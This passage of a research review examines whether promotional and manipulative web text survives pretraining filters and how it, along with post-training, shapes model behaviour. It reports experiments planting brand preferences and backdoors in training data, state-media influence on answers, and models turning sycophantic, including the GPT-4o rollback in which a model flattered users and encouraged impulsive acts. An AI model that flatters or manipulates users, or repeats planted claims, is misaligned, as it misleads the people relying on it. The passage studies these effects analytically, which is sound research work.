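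The prompt that produced the most text asks for up to eight questions with "correct answers" based on the page. Two of the published examples are about flossing, and their answers are sensible. But the model can judge correctness only from the page and its own knowledge. Given the advertorial with the invented trial, it might write the question "What does chamomile tea restore in people who sleep badly?" and present the seller's false claim, "Melatonin", as the correct answer.

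Splitting pages adds to the problem. For the question-and-answer prompt, Su and colleagues cut pages into segments so that each segment plus its prompt stayed under 1,000 tokens. An advertorial's disclaimer, if it has one, usually comes near the end, so the model would often write questions about the story from a segment that didn't identify it as an advertisement.

Developers can give the top tier even more weight during training. In one run of 15 trillion tokens, about 7.2 trillion came from Nemotron-CC. One of the developers wrote on the discussion page for Su and colleagues' paper that the model saw the original high-tier pages about five times, for a total of 2.74 trillion tokens. Those pages were 12.6% of the original text but 38% of the Nemotron-CC tokens in the run, even before counting the rewrites. The first phase used only the medium tier and above, and the second used only the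 high tier. The run apparently left out the carpet cleaner's advertisement, which was in the low tier, but would have repeated a marketing page in the high tier several times.

Later versions keep the rewriting step. According to NVIDIA (2025), the successor to the corpus released in August 2025 adds eight newer crawls and uses a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for the rephrasing. It also contains question-and-answer pairs translated into 15 languages, so a false claim from one English page could now reach a model in many languages. The recipe published in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC Data Curation* also ends by generating synthetic data.

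### Which comparisons show that polish helps

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz provide the best evidence that polish helps, because only they changed the writing while trying to keep the content fixed. But the average gain was small, and although polish can lift a page already near the threshold, a typical sales page starts well below it.

The rule-based filters point in the same direction, since they catch the crudest selling and let a fluent advertorial pass.

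Wettig and colleagues' results for page formats are mixed. FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept product pages at a higher rate than spam, but DCLM's kept spam at a higher rate than product pages. If classifiers always favoured more polished sales writing, we would expect both to keep product pages at the higher rate. The format labels don't measure polish, though.

The tier audit and the survival of planted claims don't show whether filters and rewriting favour polished manipulation over crude spam, because neither includes a matching group of crude promotional pages. The slightly lower survival of planted comments is weak evidence against a preference for planted promotion, but the comments were too short to test how polish affects a whole page.

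The evidence better supports the claim that filters favour manipulation written as a lesson, an answer or a reference article than the claim that they favour polished manipulation in general. A beautifully written sales letter will probably still score low. Sellers can use the favoured forms from the start, and a rewriting step can partly convert ordinary sales copy into them.

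## Does training on promotional or attention-seeking text change a model's behaviour?

Training on persuasive text can make a model repeat the claims in that text, although later training often weakens the effect. There is much less evidence that training on persuasive text makes a model manipulate people.

A model trained on the advertisements for sleep tea could change in three ways. It could adopt a claim, and tell anyone who asks about insomnia that chamomile restores melatonin. It could imitate a style, and describe a train timetable in the excited tone of a sales page. Or it could acquire a disposition to manipulate users, and invent a deadline to hurry someone into a decision that has nothing to do with tea. A model can show any of these changes without the others. For example, it may repeat the chamomile claim calmly and without pressuring the user.

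No experiment described here compared how models behaved toward users after training on manipulative sales copy versus honest sales copy. The closest experiments varied something related, such as the register of the training text, the number of planted brand claims or the popularity of social media posts.

### Models trained only on advertising

To compare registers, Myntti and colleagues trained a separate model on each one. Every model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, with some repetition where a register had too little text. The researchers averaged each model's accuracy over nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

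| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Instructions, descriptions and opinion | 47.5% |
| Instructions and descriptions | 46.6% |
| FineWeb | 46.6% |
| All registers in their natural proportions | 45.7% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Machine-translated text | 37.4% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

The advertising model was one of the weakest. Between 2 billion tokens and the end of training, it gained 5.7 points, about half as much as the model trained on all registers. On ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, it did worse than random guessing.

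This doesn't show that a little advertising harms a model. A model trained only on advertisements misses most of what the benchmarks cover, as does a model trained only on poems. The model trained on all registers was trained on plenty of advertising and still outscored every model trained on a single main register. Myntti and colleagues also tested several mixtures, but none included advertising, so they didn't directly compare the same mixture with and without it.

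Opinion text, which includes reviews, blogs and sermons, did surprisingly well. Adding it to instructions and descriptions raised average accuracy by almost a point, enough to beat FineWeb. A developer who chose registers by these scores would keep opinion text, including sermons, and drop shop pages.

None of the benchmarks tests honesty, flattery or pressure, so the advertising model's accuracy on science questions doesn't show how pushy it was.

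### Planted brand preferences

Graf and colleagues tested more directly whether models adopt promotional claims. They measured how often planted comments survive filtering, and also trained models from scratch on web text that contained a small, known amount of brand promotion. Each model's data favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The planted passages contained a question about the two brands and an answer that favoured the chosen one for reasons such as safety, cost or comfort.

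The researchers tested each pair with 20 new questions, comparing the probability that a model gave to an answer favouring the promoted brand with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped. A score of 50% means no preference overall, and models trained without the promotion scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added, averaged over the three pairs. "Tuned" means after instruction tuning, in which a model trains on examples of requests and good responses. The tuning data contained no planted text.

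| Model size (parameters) | Base, 0.001% of tokens | Base, 0.1% of tokens | Tuned, 0.001% of tokens | Tuned, 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The base models clearly showed the planted preference. In the largest one, reducing the planted text a hundredfold cut the effect only from 19.0 points to 11.2. Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. With the most planted text, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and about 14% in the largest. Because there were only 60 test questions, an effect of two or three points could easily be noise.

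The planted text in these runs looked like a chat between a user and an assistant, unlike most advertising. In another version, Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels, leaving a question and answer in ordinary prose. At 0.1% of tokens, this raised the largest base model's preference by 18.2 points, but after tuning the difference was −0.3 points. Part of the drop may come from the test, because the researchers questioned each base model in the format of its planted text but questioned the tuned models in a chat format. The preference could still be in the model but appear less often in a chat, which is the format that matters to most users.

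The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, and each run used 40 planted passages. If a passage had about 50 tokens, each one appeared roughly 26,000 times at the highest dose and 260 times at the lowest. Most real sales copy isn't repeated even 260 times, particularly after deduplication. Repetition probably matters, because each copy reinforces the same association. *Layer of Truth* (2025) compares this to the illusory truth effect, in which people come to believe a false statement because they have seen it many times.

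An earlier experiment found a more lasting effect. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with planted text making up 0.1%. Some of this text promoted one product over the other in each of 50 pairs, such as HP printers over Epson ones. Some of it gave wrong answers to 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Texas is larger than California.

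After pretraining, the models went through instruction tuning and a second stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. They still favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter model generated the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California, with invented areas for both.

It isn't clear why the preference lasted better here than in Graf and colleagues' larger models, because the two teams used different models, tuning data and comparisons. Both teams compared the probabilities a model assigned to two prepared answers, but did not test whether a chatbot would mention HP printers when asked for help with a paper jam.

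### Does the number of pages matter, or their share?

Both of those studies set the dose as a share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that for some behaviours the number of documents matters more. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens and planted backdoors, which are hidden responses to a particular trigger. The number of documents needed was nearly the same for all model sizes, even though the largest models saw over 40 times as much clean text as the smallest. According to Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 documents were enough.

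If promotion worked in the same way, a filter that removed most manipulative pages could still leave enough to have an effect. A corpus with 10,000 copies of a false claim would still have 1,000 after a filter removed 90% of them. Graf and colleagues' results for base models are loosely consistent with this idea. When planted text made up 0.001% of tokens, the effect grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest, which was also trained on 20 times as much planted text because its training ran longer.

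The figure of 250 doesn't apply to advertising, though. Anthropic describes the tests as simple backdoors for low-stakes behaviours. A trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the corpus, so nothing contradicts the planted documents. But a model that trains on the claim that Citroën makes better cars than Renault also trains on everything else on the web about both companies, including Renault's own advertising. An obscure product is closer to the backdoor case. If a small tea company wrote nearly every page that mentions its tea, the model would have little else to learn from.

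### State media, a case of real persuasion

Researchers wrote the brand claims in these experiments. The best evidence on persuasive writing published outside experiments comes from politics. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Their data included about 531,000 newspaper articles traced to government scripts and another 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

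In the Chinese part of CulturaX, a cleaned and deduplicated corpus made from Common Crawl, over 3.1 million documents (1.64%) contained matching passages, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a blocklist of official sites would have missed most of them.

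The share can be higher in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state-run outlets supplied up to 17.8% of the Uyghur web data in the FineWeb corpora. These figures show that a lot of state persuasion gets through cleaning, but neither study reports the share before filtering, which is needed to calculate an enrichment ratio.

Waight and colleagues tested its effect by giving Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its training data, extra pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on news from state-controlled outlets that covered similar topics and dates but had no government script, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All three then got the same instruction tuning in English. The researchers asked each version 144 questions about Chinese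 politics, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers were more favourable to the government than those of a model without the extra pretraining.

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered that it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is not, and described China as a democratic country whose system "fully reflects people's democracy".

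The unscripted news covered roughly the same subject, so the extra shift from the scripted articles must come from something else, such as their claims or repeated wording. But the 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. The researchers also updated only a small set of added weights, and they introduced the articles at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence. In a normal run, the same articles would be scattered among far more text. Waight and colleagues present the result as a plausible mechanism because they can't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

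They then looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked.

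One study looked at 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their national language. The less free a country's press was, the more models tended to favour its government in that language. Messing, a co-author of the study, later repeated the audits on newer models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. Good Authority, a political science site, shows the same pattern for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

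The audits can't isolate state media as the cause. People who live under a censored press may also write more favourably about their government, and a model would learn from that writing too. The training experiment and the matching passages make state media a likely part of the explanation.

State media also has advantages that most advertisers lack. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, keeps its wording consistent, and writes in a language with little other training text that few people use elsewhere. Tea companies, for example, contradict one another, and most write in languages with plenty of other text.

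In this case, the model learned a set of claims and some of the official phrasing. It could repeat them without having any goal of its own. Readers may still be misled, because a chatbot's answer doesn't show that a government department wrote the original.

### Popular posts and "brain rot"

The strongest claims about character come from Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They took four models that had already been through post-training, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, and gave them more pretraining on posts from Twitter, now X. They defined "junk" posts in two ways:

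- By engagement, junk meant posts of under 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had over 100 tokens and no engagement at all.
- By style, junk meant posts that GPT-4o mini judged superficial or attention-seeking, such as clickbait, exaggerated claims and conspiracy theories. The control posts were ones it judged to be of high quality. Its labels agreed with human ones 76% of the time.

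Each engagement set had about 1.2 million tokens. After the extra pretraining, every model got a short round of instruction tuning, and the "no posts" model got the same tuning. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B, with scores from 0 to 100.

| Test | No posts | Engagement: control | Engagement: junk | Style: control | Style: junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
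| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions (AdvBench) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 | 24.2 | 20.9 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.1 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 | 70.6 | 82.0 |

Both kinds of junk reduced ability, and part of the loss looks like imitation of style. After training on the engagement junk, Llama answered without reasoning first in 84% of the science questions it failed. The model was trained on very short posts and seems to have learned to write very short answers. Training on ten times as many instruction examples helped, but the best repaired model still scored 17.3 points below the original on science questions.

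The personality results sound the most like manipulation. The most relevant trait is Machiavellianism, a readiness to use other people for one's own ends, which rose from 23.7 to 33.0 with the engagement junk. But that junk consists of short, popular posts, whatever their content, and many could be jokes or football results. Nobody counted the promotional posts in either group, and the long, unpopular posts might well include more advertising than the viral ones.

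The style junk is much closer to high-pressure selling, as its definition draws on marketing tricks such as capitalised phrases like "TODAY ONLY". Yet compared with the control, training on it slightly lowered Llama's scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism and made the model more agreeable. Psychopathy rose from 25.8 to 46.1, but not steadily, as a mixture with 80% style junk scored only 9.3.

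Training on the control posts also changed the scores a great deal. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on long, unpopular posts, about half the rise seen with engagement junk. One explanation is that the original low score came largely from post-training, and almost any extra pretraining on raw posts weakens the effect of that post-training. Random guessing is a less likely explanation, because the conscientiousness score stayed close to 90 in both engagement groups.

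These scores come from TRAIT, a test that describes a situation and asks the model to choose what to do. Xing and colleagues argue that this is better than asking a model to describe itself, and that the results hold up when the wording changes, which is a fair defence against one common objection. But choosing a ruthless option in a story is different from deceiving a user. In a conversation, the model has to notice an opportunity to manipulate and write the message itself, without anyone listing it as a choice.

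Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing whether planted text can change how a model behaves. Besides the brand preferences, they planted chats in which an assistant complied with harmful requests after a trigger. After ordinary safety training, those models were no more likely than clean ones to give unsafe answers. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour properly. Another possible reason is that safety training directly covers harmful requests but not preferences between printer brands. If so, post-training would be more likely to remove a habit of pressuring users if it included situations where that habit appears.

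## Do sycophancy and manipulation come from pretraining data or from later training?

The choice of filter matters a great deal if models learn flattery and sales pressure from web pages, but cleaner web data would do little to prevent these habits if post-training produces them. Researchers have traced sycophancy through training in far more detail than manipulation, so most of the evidence below is about models that agree with users too readily.

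Models may learn sycophancy from pretraining data. Perez and colleagues, in a 2022 paper on evaluations written by language models, suggested that base models learn to agree from online discussions between people with similar views, for example on Reddit. Sales letters that praise the reader's good sense could teach the same habit. Later training may also teach sycophancy, because much of it favours answers that people or other models rate highly, and people often like to hear that they are right.

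Both accounts can be true. Pretraining may teach a model several ways to answer someone who is wrong, from blunt correction to flattery, and post-training may change how often the model uses each.

### Do base models flatter?

Perez and colleagues gave each model a short biography followed by a question. In one example, a researcher says her field is making remarkable progress, then asks whether most recent work in it is on the wrong track. The models strongly preferred the answer that matched her view. Larger models agreed more, and training on human ratings made little difference, so pretraining alone seemed to be enough to produce sycophancy.

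In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) found this odd because nothing in the prompt indicates that the assistant shares Alice's opinions. The same test gave a different result on OpenAI's models. The base models davinci and davinci-002 assigned average probabilities of 53.7% and 53.5% to the matching answer, where 50% means no tendency to agree. An OpenAI employee reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Only some of the later models, such as text-davinci-003, clearly agreed with the user.

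A base model continues a document, so its answer depends on what kind of document the prompt resembles. One commenter on the post noted that people mostly agree on some websites and mostly argue on others. But small changes in format did not explain the gap between the two sets of results. Adding "I believe the best answer is" before the answer moved davinci up to 56.7% and davinci-002 down to 52.6%. Changing the statistic also made little difference.

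More recent base models side with the user more often than OpenAI's did. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open base models on questions from the same source, and the models sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time. These figures aren't strictly comparable with OpenAI's, because Yang and colleagues had another model judge written answers and left out the unclear ones.

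### A claim in the question, or an objection to the answer

Part of the wider disagreement comes from using "sycophancy" for two behaviours: agreeing with an opinion the user states along with the question, and giving in when the user objects to the model's answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 13 versions of open models from five families, using multiple-choice questions.

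They also separated the influence of a user's claim from the firmness of the model's original answer:

lead = log *p*(own answer) − log *p*(suggested answer)

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

Suppose a quiz asks how chamomile affects melatonin, and the user suggests a wrong option. Without the suggestion, a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the wrong option 20%, so the right answer leads by log 3, or 1.1. A post-trained model gives them 95% and 1%, for a lead of 4.6. If the suggestion reduces the lead by 1.5 in both models, only the base model switches to the wrong option, so only it looks sycophantic, even though both models give the user's opinion the same weight.

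In every base model, a claim in the question changed the answer, and a professor's claim changed it more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons in each base model and its released versions, on four sets of questions, and the direction was the same in 196 of 200 cases. However, mentioning an option without endorsing it produced between half and all of the professor's effect, so much of that effect was not deference.

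When the user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models the researchers could test mostly kept their answers. The released models dropped more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. If the user instead replied with a specific wrong answer, post-trained models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the question included the same suggestion.

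Yao and colleagues conclude that deference to a claim comes from pretraining, while giving in during a conversation comes from post-training. This distinction explains several conflicts in the literature, but not the original one between Perez and colleagues and nostalgebraist, because both tested opinions stated with the question.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, attribute a larger role to post-training. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer. Llama 3.1's base model switched from a correct answer to the suggested one 11 times, while the post-trained version did so about 5,950 times. Three other model families showed a similar gap. These are counts, not rates, so a base model that answered fewer questions correctly also had fewer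 chances to switch. Yao and colleagues found the opposite when the question contained a plain suggestion: post-trained models changed their answers less often than base models.

### When assistant-style text enters pretraining

Qwen2.5, the fifth family that Gupta and colleagues tested, was the exception. Its base model followed the cues 5,580 times, more than the post-trained version's 3,680. Qwen's developers had used earlier assistant models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed to the result, but their comparison can't test that.

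Pretraining and post-training have become harder to separate because many developers now add questions and answers to the pretraining data, often near the end of pretraining. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 saved versions of models from 10 families, covering 30 lineages, each of which runs from early pretraining to one released model. In each trial, they gave the model a short moral dilemma, such as one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves so that every version started from the same position. The user then either disagreed with the verdict or made a neutral remark, and the researchers measured how much more often the verdict changed after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

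In OLMo-3 7B, that difference jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just after instruction data entered the mix. K2-Horizon was already sycophantic at its first available version. In Apertus 8B, the difference changed little during pretraining, even though the pretraining data included instruction-style text, then rose from 10 to 27 points with instruction tuning. Instruction data may explain the jump in OLMo-3, but other parts of that model's data changed at the same time, and instruction data don't always have this effect.

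Most lineages already tended to give way before post-training, which then raised or lowered that tendency by a median of 11 points. This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep their answers. One likely reason for the difference is that a model is less likely to keep a verdict that someone else wrote, especially one it would not have chosen.

Post-training mattered much more for *which* questions made a model give in. In the usual training sequences, the questions on which the base model gave in predicted little about where the released model would. The model's pattern after preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, predicted most of the released model's pattern. Two assistants built from the same base model can therefore give in about equally often but on different questions.

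These results suggest that quality filters could make a base model more sycophantic even while removing sales pages. DCLM's classifier favours pages that resemble assistant answers, and Nemotron-CC adds machine-written questions and answers. Such text might teach the model to play an agreeable assistant, but nobody has directly tested whether it increases sycophancy.

### What each stage of post-training adds

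Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues checked this by testing three open models after each stage of training. They used SycEval, which measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user argues back; the opinion test from Perez and colleagues; and ELEPHANT, which measures flattery in personal advice, such as reassuring someone whom other people judged to be in the wrong. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

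| Test | Model | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
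| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the flattery in personal advice appeared between the base model and the end of instruction tuning, when the score rose by 27 to 35 points. Preference training, which came later, raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Before that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the score they had after it.

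However, language models that had already learned from ratings wrote much of the instruction data, so it may carry the effects of their preference training. Yang and colleagues could not measure this influence because the developers of those models haven't published their full training data.

The high SycEval scores for base models also differ from Yao and colleagues' results. SycEval's objections become stronger and include justifications and citations, so a base model may treat them as evidence, whereas a plain "Are you sure?" adds no information.

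For OLMo 3, the measured effect of preference training also depends on how the test is worded. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) used 11 short challenges, such as "Isn't that the wrong answer?", on 1,000 questions that every model had answered correctly. OLMo 3 gave in 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after preference training. On SycEval, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%, perhaps because stronger arguments already persuaded the model so often before preference training.

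The increase came mostly from preference pairs in which the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, was labeled better than the answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. On the same test, the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. A model trained on those pairs alone gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the figure fell to 0.6%. Since the prompts and answers were the same in both cases, this is strong evidence that preference training can change sycophancy in either direction.

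### How a reward selects flattery

The preference explanation became popular partly because of a 2023 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They analysed human choices between pairs of answers and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People also tended to prefer truthful answers, so they were not rewarding agreement alone.

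However, agreement is often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three datasets of human choices, including the HH-RLHF data that Sharma and colleagues had used. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries.

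Much, but not all, of the preference for agreement was for agreement with claims that deserved it. For invalid moral claims, such as a user's mistaken judgement about a quarrel, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Training on people's ratings can therefore encourage or discourage flattery, depending on who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to judge.

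Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how even a modest preference for agreement can grow during training. In their idealised model, training makes each possible answer more or less common according to its reward *r* and a setting *β* for how strongly training follows the reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*βr*)

Suppose a user repeats the false claim that chamomile restores melatonin, and a model agrees with a probability of *p*. Let *a* be the average value of e^(*βr*) for agreeing answers, and *c* the average for correcting ones. After training,

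probability of agreeing = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

If the model started out agreeing 20% of the time and *a* is twice *c*, it would end up agreeing 33% of the time (0.4 ÷ 1.2). A model that started at 1% would rise only to about 2%. If *c* is twice *a* instead, the first model would fall from 20% to 11%. The formula fits the combined account well because a reward can only amplify answers that the model already sometimes gives. But *p* describes the model as it enters preference training, so it reflects instruction tuning as well as web text.

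Shapira and colleagues then scored prepared answers with publicly available reward models, which learn to predict human preferences. For about 30% to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than corrections, and picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common. On most prompts, however, corrections scored higher, and picking answers the same way made agreement less common.

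They also suggest that raters will reward agreement more when they judge answers to their own questions, because a person with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. The Chatbot Arena results fit this idea, though the data differ from the other collections in many ways.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A well-known failure at OpenAI involved users' feedback on their own conversations. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

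The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this reward, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings are a likely cause, but OpenAI published no comparison that removed one change at a time to isolate their effect.

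OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem, and none of them specifically measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The episode shows how quickly a model's manner can change between updates, but not where GPT-4o first learned to flatter.

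Pressure to agree also comes from sources other than ratings. In one experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with an automated judge. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they de-emphasised them. The researchers had chosen values likely to cause this problem. Across 14 finished models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, without any further training.

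### Can anyone trace the behaviour to particular documents?

The most direct way to show that web text is to blame would be to find the pages responsible, but finding the responsible examples proved difficult even in OLMo 3's much smaller collection of preference data. Only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model accepting a false correction. A language model classified 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user's position. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 examples that a tracing method linked to the change, but sycophancy did not fall.

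Text can apparently teach sycophancy without containing any flattery, through small differences spread across the whole collection. A filter for manipulative pages may therefore not remove manipulative behaviour. The result may not carry over to pretraining, though, because pretraining has no rejected answers to contrast with the preferred ones. Ordinary training on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of the increase.

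*Persona Vectors*, by Chen and colleagues (2025), takes another approach, representing a trait as a direction in a model's internal activity. To find the direction, researchers prompt the model to display the trait and then its opposite, and subtract the average activity for the opposite from the average for the trait. Adding this direction to the model's activity while it writes should strengthen the trait. The direction can also help researchers monitor the trait during further training or identify data likely to shift it.

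In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) applied this method to saved versions of OLMo-3 7B. They extracted a working direction for sycophancy after only 0.22% of the training text, and directions from early pretraining still made the finished assistant more sycophantic. The same was true of a trait they called "evil", which includes manipulating people. Pretraining therefore gives a model the means to portray such characters, though a base model may not behave this way unprompted.

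Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe evil behaviour as common online, which could explain why that direction formed so early. But they did not change the training text or identify the pages involved. Advertisements, novels, news reports or forum arguments might have contributed.

Yang and colleagues came closer to examining the text itself. They extracted a sycophancy direction from each finished model and measured how strongly samples of its training data activated it. Pretraining text scored lowest in all three model families, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each were for instruction tuning. Of the 3,000 pretraining documents sampled for SmolLM3, at most one ranked in the top 2.5% of all the data. If even 2% of those documents were promotional, that would be about 60, of which at most one could have scored that high.

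This is weak evidence against web promotion as a major source of sycophancy. The direction came from a model choosing between lettered answers in a conversation, so it may not respond to flattery in an ordinary web page. It also seems to respond to a cheerful tone, since high-scoring examples often contained words such as "glad" and "fun". Yang and colleagues did not score sales copy separately.

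*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues, 2026) changed the pretraining text directly, but the changes were to writing about how AI systems behave. None of these studies varied the amount of sales copy.

### Manipulation

Much less research traces manipulation through the stages of training. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that both post-training and prompting could make models more persuasive, so a developer can increase persuasiveness without changing the pretraining data. But a more persuasive model isn't necessarily more manipulative.

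Sycophancy is an imperfect guide to manipulation because a sycophantic model defers to the user, while a model that invents a deadline is pressuring the user. A reward based on immediate approval could reinforce both behaviors, since both can please people in the short term. But a hard sell might annoy users enough to earn a thumbs-down, and then the same reward would suppress it. The selection formula applies in either case, but nobody has measured its terms for sales pressure.

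The table separates what experiments have established about web promotion and assistants from what remains an inference.

| Possible link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional writing remains after filtering | Shown | Labels on pages in several corpora |
| Repeated promotional claims change a base model's preferences | Shown in small models | Planted brand comparisons, whose effect post-training often weakened |
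| Pretraining gives models the means to portray flatterers and manipulators | Shown | Moskvoretskii and colleagues' steering experiments |
| Preference training can raise or lower sycophancy | Shown | Blank and colleagues' swapped labels |
| Promotional pages help to teach models flattery and pressure | Inferred | These pages contain both, but so do conversations and fiction |
| Post-training amplifies pressure learned from sales copy | Inferred | Shapira and colleagues' formula, if users reward such pressure |
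| More sales copy in pretraining makes an assistant more sycophantic or manipulative | Untested | Requires models that differ only in how much sales copy they learn from |

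## Can developers filter out manipulation on purpose, and at what cost?

The filters described so far affect manipulation mostly by accident. A developer who wanted to target it could drop whole pages, delete only the promotional lines, train less often on commercial kinds of text, or keep the pages and mark them. No study described here has tested any of these methods on manipulation itself.

Developers already deliberately filter out other kinds of harmful text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and not-safe-for-work material from the training text of Beam, a new language model. Beam's developers plan to add detectors for individual harms, but their list doesn't currently include manipulation.

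### Dropping pages by label

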